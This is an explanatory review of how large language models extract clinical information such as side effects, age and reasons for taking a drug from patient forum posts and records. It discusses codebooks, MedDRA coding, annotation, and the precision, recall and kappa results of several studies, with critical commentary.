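# Large language models for extracting clinical information from informal text: reliability, errors and the dispute over clinical use

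## How a patient's post becomes clinical data

Extracting clinical information from informal text means turning what patients write in everyday language, in forum posts, drug reviews or messages to a clinic, into rows of a table. Each column is a clinical variable, a defined item of health information such as age, drug taken or side effect. Researchers increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this task. They write instructions in ordinary prose, the model processes the posts one at a time, and a program collects its answers.

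Much of the demand comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they reach the market. Official reporting is slow and incomplete, which is why researchers looked for other sources, according to a 2024 scoping review, *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of reported adverse events, FAERS. Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) note in *AskGLP1* that manufacturers submit most FAERS reports and that these lean towards serious outcomes. Many patients never file a report. Some do not know the reporting system and others cannot follow its terminology, according to Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media*.

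Physicians learn about illicit drugs mostly from overdoses, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform*, searched 6,435 Reddit posts for the doses and effects that users describe. Earlier, Frost, Okun and colleagues (2011), in *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, drew on PatientsLikeMe, an online patient registry whose members could enter side effects in their own words. Snell, Westhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset From AskDocs Subreddit*, suggest that clinicians and public health researchers could use such a dataset to spot emerging health problems and common misconceptions.

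How much detail a post needs depends on who will use it. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, the ideal post for a drug-safety assessor includes the patient's age and sex, the severity of the reaction, how soon it began, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again. The regulatory minimum is much lower. Before a company submits a case, FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) calls for only an adverse event, a suspect drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. An age category is enough to make a patient identifiable, but a username alone is not. Under this guidance, companies should keep the reporter's own words and avoid inferences, and they do not have to search forums they do not run.

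### One post, step by step

The following post is invented, though each of its difficulties is common in real ones.

> In my 50s, on Zep since March. I was terrified of getting pancreatitis. Instead I got queasy the day after every shot, so I've stayed on 2.5 and not gone up. My husband takes it too and he gets awful headaches.

"Zep" is Zepbound, a brand of tirzepatide, one of the GLP-1 medications that people take for diabetes and weight loss. Most readers will see at once that the writer is reporting one side effect of their own, nausea after injections.

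Early software searched for fixed patterns of characters or for words on a list, and later classifiers learned from posts that people had labelled by hand. The patterns failed on everyday wording. Snell and colleagues give examples from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, including a Japanese man with a "white lump" on his elbow, a writer who is "Mid-30s F", and a minor who mentions her period without ever stating her sex. In the invented post, a search for symptom words would return pancreatitis and headaches along with the nausea.

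AskGLP1 is a convenient example of the newer method because Xue and colleagues published their prompts word for word. It draws on Reddit posts and on reviews from WebMD, a consumer health site. Many Reddit posts only ask questions or pass on news, so a language-model classifier selects those that report a personal experience. It keeps a post if the drug is identifiable, if the writer or another specific person really used it, and if there is clinical detail, such as when a symptom began. The invented post meets all three criteria, but it is too short to have reached the classifier. The team had already discarded every Reddit post with forty or fewer distinct content words to reduce the collection to the million or so posts its budget allowed. The classifier kept about a quarter of the remaining 1,030,309 posts.

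A second model then extracts the data. It receives the post as numbered sentences, along with instructions and a schema, which is a fixed form listing every field and its allowed values. Under AskGLP1's rules, the completed form for the invented post would look roughly as follows, with "null" marking an empty field.

| Field | Relevant words | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | "Zep" | Zepbound (tirzepatide) |
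| Reason for taking it | none | none recorded |
| Side effect | "queasy" | queasy |
| Dose at the time | "2.5" | 2.5 |
| How long it lasted | none | null |
| Intensity | none | null |
| Action taken | "stayed on 2.5 instead of going up" | dose increase paused |
| Writer's age group | "In my 50s" | null |
| Writer's sex | "My husband" | null |

Pancreatitis is missing because the writer only feared it. The headaches are missing because this form covers only the writer's own experience. No age group is recorded because "in my 50s" overlaps two of the permitted groups, 45–54 and 55–64. The prompt also forbids inferring the writer's sex from "my husband".

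A drug-safety officer could take quite different data from the same four sentences. "In my 50s" would be enough to establish an identifiable patient under the FDA's criteria. The husband might even count as a second case, since he is a specific man on a named drug and the person describing his headaches presumably has firsthand knowledge of them. Such choices belong in a codebook, the written rules that define each variable and what counts as each value. When a language model extracts the data, most of these rules go into the prompt.

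Other teams use a similar form. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) run one extraction pass over posts about psychiatric medicines that also extracts the relations between entries: whether a drug treats a condition, causes an effect, or causes an effect when withdrawn.

AskGLP1 then links each value to the sentence it came from. For "queasy", the model must also return the sentence number, 3, and a program checks that the word or a close variant occurs there. If the check fails, the model extracts from the post once more, and the program drops whatever fails again, as it did with 575 of 384,236 relations. The check guards well against invented wording but cannot catch a misreading. A model that attributed the husband's headaches to the writer could cite sentence 4 and pass.

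The last step translates the symptom into MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for coding side effects. Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues (2018), in *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information to the Medical Dictionary*, note that patients describe their experiences differently from clinicians. Without a shared vocabulary, nobody could count "queasy" and "nauseous" together or compare either with FAERS. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, describe a hierarchy of five levels. The lowest holds the most specific terms, including lay expressions, and each of these belongs to a Preferred Term, the level used for most comparisons. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* places "queasy", the word in the invented post, under the Preferred Term Nausea, which sits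 under Nausea and vomiting symptoms, then Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms, then Gastrointestinal disorders.

To code a phrase in MedDRA, AskGLP1 uses one model to find the ten lowest-level terms closest in meaning, out of 82,124, and a second to choose one of them or none. "Food noise", which users of GLP-1 drugs often write about, has no suitable term, so it stays uncoded. Most of the form is not coded in MedDRA. The *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), from ICH, the international council that owns the dictionary, lists age, sex, most drug names and descriptors of severity as outside MedDRA's scope.

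Coding can also overstate a complaint. Guellil and colleagues quote a patient on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin whose "stomach is a cement mixer" and match the phrase to Stomach perforation. A perforated stomach is a surgical emergency, and nothing in the quotation suggests one. Under AskGLP1's instructions, the coding model may not upgrade a symptom to a diagnosis in this way.

### Explicit and inferential variables

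An explicit variable has a value stated in the text, which a reader can copy or lightly reformat. In the invented post, the symptom and the dose are explicit. An inferential variable has a value the reader must work out from context, timing, cause or clinical knowledge. The reason for taking the drug is inferential because the writer never gives one, though weight loss is a fair guess since Zepbound is a weight-management brand. Whether the injections caused the nausea is also inferential and has to be judged from timing. AskGLP1 accepts such timing as a reported link between drug and symptom, but not as proof of cause.

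Information in a post can be more or less explicit. "Zep" is explicit only to someone who knows the nickname, and "2.5" lacks a unit. "In my 50s" gives an age range plainly but doesn't settle which age group the patient belongs to.

How often people agree when labelling posts gives some evidence that certain details take more inference than others. Kouzy, Attar-Olyaee and colleagues (2024), in *QuaLLM-Health*, had two experts label 100 Reddit entries about GLP-1 drugs and cancer, and measured agreement with a kappa statistic, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.8 or more on whether the writer had survived cancer and on which cancer it was. It was between 0.6 and 0.8 on whether the diagnosis came after the drug and on whether the writer was worried about the risk. It was below 0.6 for tone and overall sentiment, and the team left those variables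 out when it scored the model. The experts also agreed better on remarks that the drugs might lower cancer risk than on remarks about increased risk, though it is hard to see why the second should take more inference. With 100 entries, some of these differences are probably noise.

A codebook can also change where a variable falls on the scale. AskGLP1's rule about husbands requires sex to be stated explicitly, but a looser rule might let a reader record "female" for the AskDocs writer who mentions her period. Strict rules depend on abstention, meaning that the model gives no value when the text does not settle it.

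### Who decides what is correct

Scoring a model requires a reference standard, the set of labels that count as correct. Usually, annotators first label the text independently, using the codebook. The team measures how often they agree, then settles each disagreement on one label, which is called adjudication. Kouzy and colleagues adjudicated by discussion. Xue and colleagues also used two annotators per item, and hid the system's answers from them.

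In practice, labeling often departs from the plan. Snell and colleagues planned for three medical students to label each of 3,600 posts, with the majority deciding. Only two of the nine batches were labeled by all three students. Five were labeled by two, and the team dropped the other two batches, which left 2,800 posts. When two students disagreed on any of the 2,000 posts that only they had labeled, there was no majority, so the lead researcher, who had also written the guidelines, decided. This keeps the labels consistent, but it makes one person's reading the standard in the hard cases.

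Published annotation guidelines are also rare. Guellil and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of side effects in social media and found comprehensive guidelines in 12% of them. In most of these studies, readers can see the scores but cannot check what the annotators counted as a side effect.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Xue and colleagues tested AskGLP1's first step, choosing which posts to keep, on 200 posts that annotators had also labelled.

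| | Annotators: keep | Annotators: drop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: keep | 41 | 6 | 47 |
| Model: drop | 18 | 135 | 153 |
| Total | 59 | 141 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, here 41 of 47, or 0.87. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 41 of 59, or 0.69. F1, here 0.77, is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), and it is low if either is low.

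Plain accuracy, the share of posts on which model and annotators agree, is 176 of 200, or 0.88. That sounds better than it is, because a program that dropped every post without reading it would score 0.705. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The model kept 23.5% of the posts and the annotators 29.5%. If both had sorted at random in those proportions, they would have agreed to keep 0.235 × 0.295 of the posts and to drop 0.765 × 0.705 of them, which comes to 0.609 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

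(0.88 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609) = 0.69

The program that drops everything gets a kappa of zero. On the scale that Snell and colleagues use, values from 0.60 to 0.79 count as moderate agreement and those from 0.80 to 0.90 as strong. Two pairs of human annotators labelled these posts. Before adjudication, the annotators in one pair agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, and those in the other pair at 0.70.

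Some errors in such a table are not misreadings. In four of the six posts counted as wrongly kept, the writer named the drug only by its dose. The model's instructions allowed this, while the annotators' instructions left it to their judgment. If the annotators had accepted those four posts, precision would have been 45 of 47, or 0.96, with no change in the model. Xue and colleagues also used these 200 posts to choose between two versions of the model's instructions, so the scores may be slightly too high.

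Calculating kappa requires a count of correct rejections, which is 135 in the table. No such count exists for free-form items such as side effects, because there is no limit to the symptoms a writer did not mention. Precision, recall and F1 can be calculated without it. The reference standard for the invented post would list one side effect, so a model that returned both "queasy" and "pancreatitis" would score a recall of 1 and a precision of one half.

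Losses also build up from step to step. AskGLP1's first step finds 69% of the posts that report an experience, and its extraction step finds 78% of the side effects in the Reddit posts that remain. If the missed posts mentioned side effects as often as the others, about 54% of the side effects that people reported in the cleaned collection would reach the final table.

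## How closely models match human labels on patient posts

Most evidence on extraction from patient posts comes from studies that score a model against human labels. The main scores are often in the eighties or nineties. How impressive they are depends on what the model had to find, how rare it was, and how the team created the human labels.

### The AskDocs study

Snell and colleagues ran one of the larger comparisons, on 2,800 posts from AskDocs. They recruited 27 medical students, each available for about ten hours, which allowed a minute and a half per post. The students filled in a form with 15 fields. Eight covered sex, gender identity, age, race, height, weight and the units of the last two. The others asked whether the post was about a diagnosis, a symptom or a treatment, whether the condition was chronic, whether the writer had already seen a doctor, whom the post concerned, and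 its main topic.

Snell and colleagues gave the same form to several models, along with instructions and a few worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 tied for the highest average accuracy, 87.4%, with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. GPT-4 did better on simple fields such as sex and age, and Llama was slightly ahead on the more subjective ones. Llama's prompt contained seven examples and GPT-4's only two, because seven would have cost too much, and the team acknowledges that this may explain Llama's edge.

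All the models were weaker on chronic conditions, consultation status and whom the post concerned. The students also disagreed with each other on these fields, since posts can be ambiguous. One writer asks whether children need antibiotics for a urinary infection and describes a seven-year-old girl, without saying that she is the writer's daughter. Another posts two-week-old pictures of what may be bug bites and still has the bumps, but it is unclear whether that counts as chronic.

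The correct labels for such posts are uncertain, which makes it hard to score a model against them. On the 2,000 posts with only two annotators, the lead researcher broke ties, so a model could lose a point for agreeing with the overruled student. The students also had an advantage when the team compared them with the standard, because any label on which both annotators of a post agreed became correct by definition. If each student took one batch, as the plan of three students for each of nine batches implies, the final labels came from only about 16 of the 27 students.

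The models' confidence intervals may be narrower than people's only because the models were scored on more posts. A student who labelled one batch of 400 posts would have an interval more than twice as wide as that of a model scored on all 2,800, even if the two were equally accurate. Snell and colleagues instead take the narrower intervals as a sign that the models were more consistent than people.

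The average across the whole form may be misleading because more than half the fields were demographic details or units, which are the easiest to copy. Scores for each field, such as those Xue and colleagues report for AskGLP1, are more useful to anyone who needs one particular variable.

Both leading models, GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), are also old. Current models would probably beat 87.4%, at least on the fields where the students agreed. There may be little room for improvement on the disputed fields, because even a more accurate model would still have to predict how the lead researcher had settled each disagreement.

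### When one answer dominates

After the comparison, the team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label about 30,000 more posts. The estimated cost was $285, compared with $7,500 for human labelling and $16,200 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 labelled 95% of the posts as being about the writer's own health.

That figure is based on the model's answers in a field where models did poorly. The labels also imply that only seven or eight writers in 30,000 were asking about a parent, which seems very low for a forum where people ask about sick relatives. But if 95% is right, a program that always answered "self", without reading anything, would be 95% accurate.

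The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, of which 950 concern the writer and 50 concern someone else. It compares that program with a hypothetical model designed to find the 50.

| | Always answers "self" | Tries to find the others |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about someone else that it finds | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Posts about the writer that it gets wrong | 0 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
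| Recall for posts about someone else | 0 | 0.80 |
| Precision for posts about someone else | undefined | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

Accuracy doesn't show that the imaginary model, which scores lower, is the only one useful for studying parents who ask about their children. It also doesn't show that this model is still far from good, since 60 of the 100 posts it picks out are mistakes.

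*Waldo* (Desai, Tiyyala and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for adverse events in Reddit posts about cannabis products. The study used 10,000 posts from a forum on delta-8-THC, a compound sold in many such products, in which human annotators had found 335 possible adverse events. GPT-3.5, given the annotators' instructions, reached an accuracy of 94.4%, which is lower than the 96.65% it would have scored by answering "no" every time.

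GPT-3.5 found 172 of the 335 reports, which the program that labels every post negative would have missed, but it also raised 401 false alarms. Its precision was 0.30, its recall 0.51 and its F1 0.38. Waldo scored an F1 of 0.95, with 22 false alarms and 12 misses. The team built Waldo by fine-tuning (further training) RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on labelled posts.

The size of that gap is hard to trust. The error counts for Waldo match its stated accuracy only if they cover all 10,000 posts, which presumably include posts it was trained on. GPT-3.5 had no such training, and the team left it on default settings that make its answers partly random. In a fairer test, Desai and colleagues ran Waldo on posts from 20 other cannabis forums and had two annotators review 250 of the posts it flagged. The annotators confirmed 215 of these (86%), compared with a precision of 93.6%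 on the original forum. That is still a good result, but the annotators reviewed only flagged posts, so the test doesn't measure how many adverse events Waldo missed.

### First-person accounts of cancer

A sample that is too balanced can also be misleading. In *Characterizing Cancer Symptom Experiences and Related Psychosocial Concerns Through Chinese Social Media*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 338,913 distinct posts from two Chinese platforms, Xiaohongshu and Zhihu. To select only posts in which patients described their own cancer, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first with a prompt meant to catch every possible case and then with a stricter one. This left 26,086 posts.

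To check the sorting, the team drew 200 posts the model had kept and 200 it had rejected. Two research assistants with backgrounds in cancer nursing labelled all 400 without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on 357 (kappa 0.784), and a third researcher settled the other 43. Against the settled labels, the model was 82.2% accurate (kappa 0.645).

The model therefore agreed with the human labels noticeably less than the two nurses agreed with each other. The two kappas measure slightly different things, though, because the nurses' labels were compared before their disagreements were settled, while the model was compared with the settled labels, which the nurses had largely produced.

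According to counts reconstructed from the published percentages, 153 of the 200 posts the model kept were first-person accounts and 47 were not, so almost a quarter of the posts in the final collection may not belong there. Of the 200 posts it rejected, 24 were first-person accounts that it should have kept. The model therefore found 153 of the 177 first-person accounts in the sample, a recall of 86.4%.

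That recall almost certainly doesn't hold for the whole collection. The sample had equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, but in the full collection the model rejected twelve posts for every one it kept. If 12% of all 312,827 rejected posts were also first-person accounts, the model missed about 37,500 such accounts. It correctly kept about 20,000, so its recall across the collection would be roughly 35%.

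This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 24 errors to more than 300,000 posts and assumes that the 200 rejected posts were typical. Even so, the true figure is likely to be well under one half. Missing that many accounts need not distort the study's findings if the missed posts resemble the others. But if the model tended to miss posts that mention cancer only in passing, for example, the collection would over-represent patients who write about it at length.

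The team also tested whether GPT-4o-mini could identify which, if any, of six symptoms were described in each of 300 kept posts. Its agreement with two research assistants was excellent for disturbed sleep (kappa 0.90 with both) but much lower for impaired physical function (0.56 with one and 0.62 with the other). Pain, anxiety, depression and fatigue fell in between, at 0.66 to 0.78. Yu and colleagues did not validate the model's labels for cancer type, disease stage or ways of coping, which they treated as secondary.

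The posts were very short, with a median length of 36 Chinese characters. Age and sex are among the easiest fields to extract from AskDocs posts, but only 3.8% of posts in this collection explicitly gave an age and 1.6% a sex. Even a model that extracted age perfectly would not produce usable age data for this collection.

### Small samples and tuned prompts

Two earlier studies report good agreement on samples that are either small or not quite independent of the model's instructions.

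In the first study, QuaLLM-Health, Kouzy and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their 100 entries about GLP-1 drugs and cancer. With the first prompt, F1 averaged 0.80 across 13 variables, but the model scored only 0.54 on the type of cancer and 0.64 on deciding which posts were relevant. The team then studied its errors, wrote new examples of the kinds of cases it got wrong, and tested it again. After several rounds, the average reached 0.90 and the score for type of cancer reached 0.91.

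They avoided copying any of the 100 entries into the prompt. But they used the same entries to find the errors and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to those posts. A second set of labelled posts, used only for the final test, would have shown how much. Performance on the other 1,959 entries to which they applied the prompt is probably below 0.90.

Some answers were also rare in the sample. Only two entries mentioned pancreatic cancer, and only nine writers were looking for information about cancer risk. Answering "no" every time would be right 91% of the time for the cancer risk variable, so the paper's reported accuracy of at least 0.85 for every variable is little evidence that a model can identify those nine writers.

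The second study extracted symptoms without a fixed list of answers. Hossain, Preum and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Symptoms of Complex Conditions From Online Discourse (Subreddit to Symptomatology)*, used GPT-3.5 to pull phrases about physical symptoms from a Reddit forum on polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal condition. Two graduate students who were active in women's health forums did the same for 500 posts. After reaching 92% agreement on a trial set of 30, they each labelled a different half.

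For each post, the team divided the number of phrases that appeared on both the annotator's list and the model's list by the number of distinct phrases on either. One woman wrote that she had cramping and sharp pains and hadn't had a period since December. The annotator recorded all three symptoms, but GPT-3.5 returned only the cramping and the pains, so the post scored two out of three, or 0.67.

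The average over the 500 posts was 0.74, but the median was a perfect 1.0. Much of the difference came from 63 posts that scored zero. Most of these were very short and mentioned no symptoms, but the model extracted some anyway. For example, it extracted "weightloss" and "hormones" as symptoms from a question about whether weight loss affects hormones in the syndrome.

This mattered less for Hossain and colleagues, who wanted a list of symptoms for the whole forum. If the model missed a symptom in one post, it usually found it in another. When they pooled the phrases from all 500 posts, the overlap between the model's list and the human one rose to 0.89. So the same extraction can be good enough for listing the symptoms people report but too unreliable for recording what a particular patient has.

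### Prompted models against smaller trained ones

Small models fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled posts have beaten large models given only a prompt in some more recent comparisons and lost to them in others. Earlier, Waldo beat GPT-3.5, and for several years it was reasonable to expect the small fine-tuned model to win.

In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition*, Dey, Powell and colleagues (2026) found that the small model performed better. Their dataset, RedditImpacts 2.0, contains 1,378 posts about nonmedical opioid use. Two annotators with training in linguistics marked the exact words that described a clinical consequence for the writer, such as "depressed", or a social one, such as "lost my job". They labelled the same posts until they agreed more than 95% of the time, then divided the rest between them. Their kappa on the shared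 posts was 0.81.

Marking exact words is harder than answering yes or no. The scoring gave credit for partial matches, so if the annotators marked "lost my job" and a model marked "lost my job and", the model would get full recall and a precision of three quarters for that phrase.

On 278 test posts, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-large model had an F1 of 0.61. The best prompted model, GPT-4o with three examples chosen for their similarity to each post, scored 0.44. The gap was widest for social consequences, where DeBERTa-large scored 0.50 and GPT-4o scored 0.26. GPT-4o tended to mark too much. For example, it marked both symptoms in "Helps with the restlessness and anxiety", although the instructions covered only first-person experiences. Both models marked "criminal record" as a social consequence in a post whose writer had no criminal record.

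The ranking is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap. DeBERTa's score of 0.61 is near the top of its interval, which runs from 0.43 to 0.62. Dey and colleagues also contrast that score with the annotators' kappa of 0.81 and conclude that models remain well behind experts. They may well be right, but F1 and kappa are different measures, so the two scores can't be compared directly. An F1 score between the two annotators would have been comparable.

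The result was the opposite for tweets about influenza. In *Mining Social Media Data for Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, Xu, López García and colleagues (2025) wanted to know who had received a flu vaccine and who had tested positive or negative for flu, in the current season or an earlier one. Two annotators with biomedical backgrounds labelled 4,216 tweets. On the 600 they both labelled, their agreement (F1) was 0.91 for tests and 0.82 for vaccination.

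The team gave Llama 3 70B two examples for each label, including the reasoning behind each answer, and compared it with three fine-tuned models of the BERT family. For vaccination, Llama and the best fine-tuned model were nearly tied, with overall F1 scores of 84.9 and 84.5 out of 100. For flu tests, Llama led by 95.0 to 91.8. Its lead was larger on current positive tests, at 88.9 to 77.3.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data. The fine-tuned models had 1,977 training tweets for vaccination but only 990 for tests, and few of those reported a positive result. A prompted model needs only a handful of examples, so the shortage did not hurt it. This makes sense, but the test set was also small. Only about 17 of its 282 tweets would have reported a current positive test, so the eleven-point lead amounts to a difference of a few tweets.

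Llama's performance also depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples or reasoning steps, its score for vaccination fell to 75.1, below all three fine-tuned models. For flu tests, it did better when the team asked about the result first and then about the season in a separate prompt. Combining the two questions lowered its scores on current positive and negative tests by about six points. If a study tries only one simple prompt and finds that a fine-tuned model does better, the prompt may be the reason.

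The shared tasks of the Social Media Mining for Health workshop, competitions in which many teams work on the same data, ought to be a better guide. In 2026, 110 teams from 31 countries registered for the eight tasks, according to *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health* (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues, 2026).

One 2026 task was to detect adverse drug events in posts in German, French, Russian, English, Mandarin, Japanese and Persian. *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026* (Das, Aich and Chowdhury, 2026) describes an entry that used a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The model had no training examples in Persian. Its macro F1, an average of separate F1 scores, was 0.609, compared with a median of 0.580 and a mean of 0.547 across entries.

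Fine-tuned models had also done well the year before. *Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers* describes one team's entries in two of the 2025 tasks, both above the average and the median. Its fine-tuned model scored 0.633 on adverse drug events in four languages, and a group of five fine-tuned models scored 0.951 on Reddit posts about the shingles vaccine. The scores were more than thirty points apart even though the team used the same general method for both, so the task evidently matters much more than most choices of model.

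Small fine-tuned models are still competitive on patient posts, but beating the median team doesn't establish that they beat the best prompted model. Chan, Gryboski and colleagues (2026) report in their overview of a different 2026 task, detecting insomnia from hospital notes, that the best results came from large language models working through a fixed series of steps, with ordinary software applying set rules to their output. Clinicians write hospital notes, so this result may not carry over to patients' Reddit posts.

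Fine-tuning still seems worthwhile when a team has plenty of labelled posts and needs exact wording, while prompting is attractive when labels are scarce. This may change, because the large models in the Reddit and Twitter comparisons were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and others of similar age, and their successors are much more capable. A new comparison on RedditImpacts 2.0 with these newer models would be inexpensive and more informative than further debate about the old results.

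### Agreement with a codebook and the truth of a post

A high score in any of these studies means a model applied one codebook to posts from one platform much as a few trained people did. With a different codebook, the same answers might score differently. On one post about polycystic ovary syndrome, the annotator recorded insulin resistance as a symptom and GPT-3.5 recorded malaise instead. The model lost credit for leaving out insulin resistance, although Hossain and colleagues themselves call it ambiguous as a symptom.

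Sometimes the human label is wrong. A tweet dated 2 December 2020 described an illness lasting from November to late December, with negative flu tests. Llama correctly dated the illness to an earlier winter, since late December 2020 had not yet arrived. The annotator had assigned it to the current season, so the model's answer counted as an error.

None of these comparisons tests whether a post is true. The teams did not check posts against medical records, which is generally impossible with anonymous accounts. For example, Waldo flagged a post from someone whose ears had been ringing for several days and who suspected CBD, a cannabis compound. The flag was correct under the codebook, whether or not CBD contributed to the ringing.

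The number of patients is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues had no user identifiers, so they could not tell whether ten posts about pain came from ten people or from one. They therefore report shares of posts rather than of patients. This problem would remain even if a model matched every human label in their collection.

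## Stated facts and inferred facts: where the errors concentrate

Xue and colleagues scored each field of AskGLP1 separately, and the scores differed widely. They used GPT-6 Luna for extraction, which OpenAI released in 2026, so its errors are harder to attribute to old technology than those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

The test covered 200 Reddit posts and 100 WebMD reviews that the team had not used to develop the instructions. Few Reddit posts give an age or a reason for taking the drug, so the team deliberately included 55 posts that state an age or sex and 65 whose wording suggests a reason. It then weighted precision and recall to match the full collection. These are the results for Reddit:

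| Field | Items in the reference standard | Precision | Recall | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 54 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 (kappa) |
| Sex | 41 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 (kappa) |
| Drug | 132 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 (F1) |
| Side effect | 265 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 (F1) |
| Reason for taking the drug | 28 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.21 (F1) |

When writers stated their age or sex, the model almost always copied it correctly, and it never invented either. Side effects were harder to extract because writers name the symptom but may not link it to the drug. The team's later comparison with FAERS depends on these side effects. When the model extracted reasons, about two in five of its answers had no match in the reference standard.

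That last score is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.81) because there were only 28 reasons to find. The annotators also co-wrote the paper. They could not see the system's answers, but they presumably knew what its instructions were meant to achieve. Outsiders working only from the written rules might have agreed even less.

The two annotators disagreed about reasons in 116 of the 200 Reddit posts. The final standard contains only 28 reasons, so at least 88 of the disputed posts ended up with none. In most of these disputes, one annotator had seen a reason where the rules allowed none, and the model tended to make the same mistake. Xue and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the question of whether a goal or outcome that the reader infers should count as a stated reason.

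### How a codebook turns an inference into a stated fact

Under AskGLP1's instructions, a reason counts only if the writer ties it to the drug with a word such as "for", "because" or "so". "I have insulin resistance, so I should be on this" counts, but "I have 60 pounds to lose" does not. "Working great for weight loss" is also excluded, because it describes a result.

Under the codebook, weight loss counts as the reason for taking Zepbound only if the writer says so, and the same rule applies to the writer's sex. Most readers would infer that reason for someone in a Zepbound forum with 60 pounds to lose, and they would nearly always be right, but the inference doesn't count as a stated fact.

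About half of the unmatched reasons were weight goals of this kind. If the codebook had accepted them, the model's precision would have been close to 0.8 with the same output. Recall might have fallen, because the annotators would then have added weight goals that the model had missed. The 0.58 therefore partly measures how well the model followed a strict rule, and many of the reasons counted as errors are probably true.

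Other fields have similar rules. "Since starting Zep I get headaches" counts as a side effect, but not if the writer adds "maybe" or "not sure" about the cause. For intensity, "severe" and "extreme" count but "awful", "terrible" and "worst" do not, so the field stays empty when a writer calls their nausea the worst of their life. The general instruction is to leave out any unclear case.

Strict extraction rules leave many fields empty. In AskGLP1's final collection, only 9.3% of the Reddit posts have a recorded age group and about 7% have a recorded sex. The entries are very reliable, but a researcher comparing older and younger patients can use less than a tenth of the posts.

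AskGLP1 also makes one large inference outside the language model. For 43% of the side effects extracted from Reddit, the writer never names the drug, calling it "my shot" or something similar. A program then fills in the ingredient from the forum's topic, which it can do in nearly all of these cases. This guess is sensible, but the drug scores in the table don't test it because they cover only what the model extracted from the text.

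WebMD avoids much of the problem because its review form has a field for the condition treated, so many reviewers state their reason for treatment before writing the review. Even in the free text of the reviews, the model's precision for reasons was 0.87, though this figure is based on only 14 reasons.

### The same pattern in hospital records

In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in formal hospital records. The scores may not carry over to forum posts, but the study is useful because two people sorted the questions by how much reasoning they required, and did so before seeing any of the model's answers.

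The questions came from a US registry of heart procedures, which hospitals fill in from patients' records. Two certified abstractors answered up to 232 questions for each of 25 patients and settled their disagreements by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, answered the simpler ones. The results below cover the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

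| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | 62 | 96% | Did the patient get this drug at discharge? |
| Presence of a condition | 41 | 95% | Does the patient have hypertension? |
| Administrative | 18 | 94% | What is the patient's sex? |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | 10 | 90% | What was the hemoglobin level? |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 77% | Why did the patient need the procedure? |
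| Event timing | 4 | 62% | When did the patient arrive? |

The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before discussing them. The model had instructions to answer only when confident, but it declined to answer 1% of the time. On timing questions, it declined 4.9% of the time and got more than a third of its answers wrong.

AskGLP1 had a milder version of this problem when it matched patients' wording to MedDRA terms. Annotators accepted its choice for 96 of 100 side effects and 89 of 100 reasons. For all 11 rejected reasons, the annotators found that no available term fitted, but the model had picked one anyway.

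The 62% accuracy for timing is an average across only four questions. Accuracy was 20% for arrival time, 60% for discharge time, and 80% and 88% for the other two. Without the arrival question, the average would be 76%, almost the same as for clinical interpretation, so the evidence that timing is especially hard comes from one question tested on 25 patients.

The model also had more to read for the timing questions. The team gave it the whole record for arrival, discharge and the start of the procedure, but for most questions supplied only the types of document likely to contain the answer. The form of the answer matters too, because a program that always answered "no" would do well on whether a rare complication occurred, but no such shortcut exists for a date and time.

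These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. The stronger model answered the harder questions, and the interpretation questions had a narrower set of documents but still scored 77%. But the differences make it difficult to say how much of the drop comes from inference itself.

Some individual questions also don't fit the pattern. An administrative question that asked for a last name scored only 48%. A yes-or-no question about previous heart attacks scored 68%, in part because records mix heart attacks that patients reported with ones that doctors confirmed.

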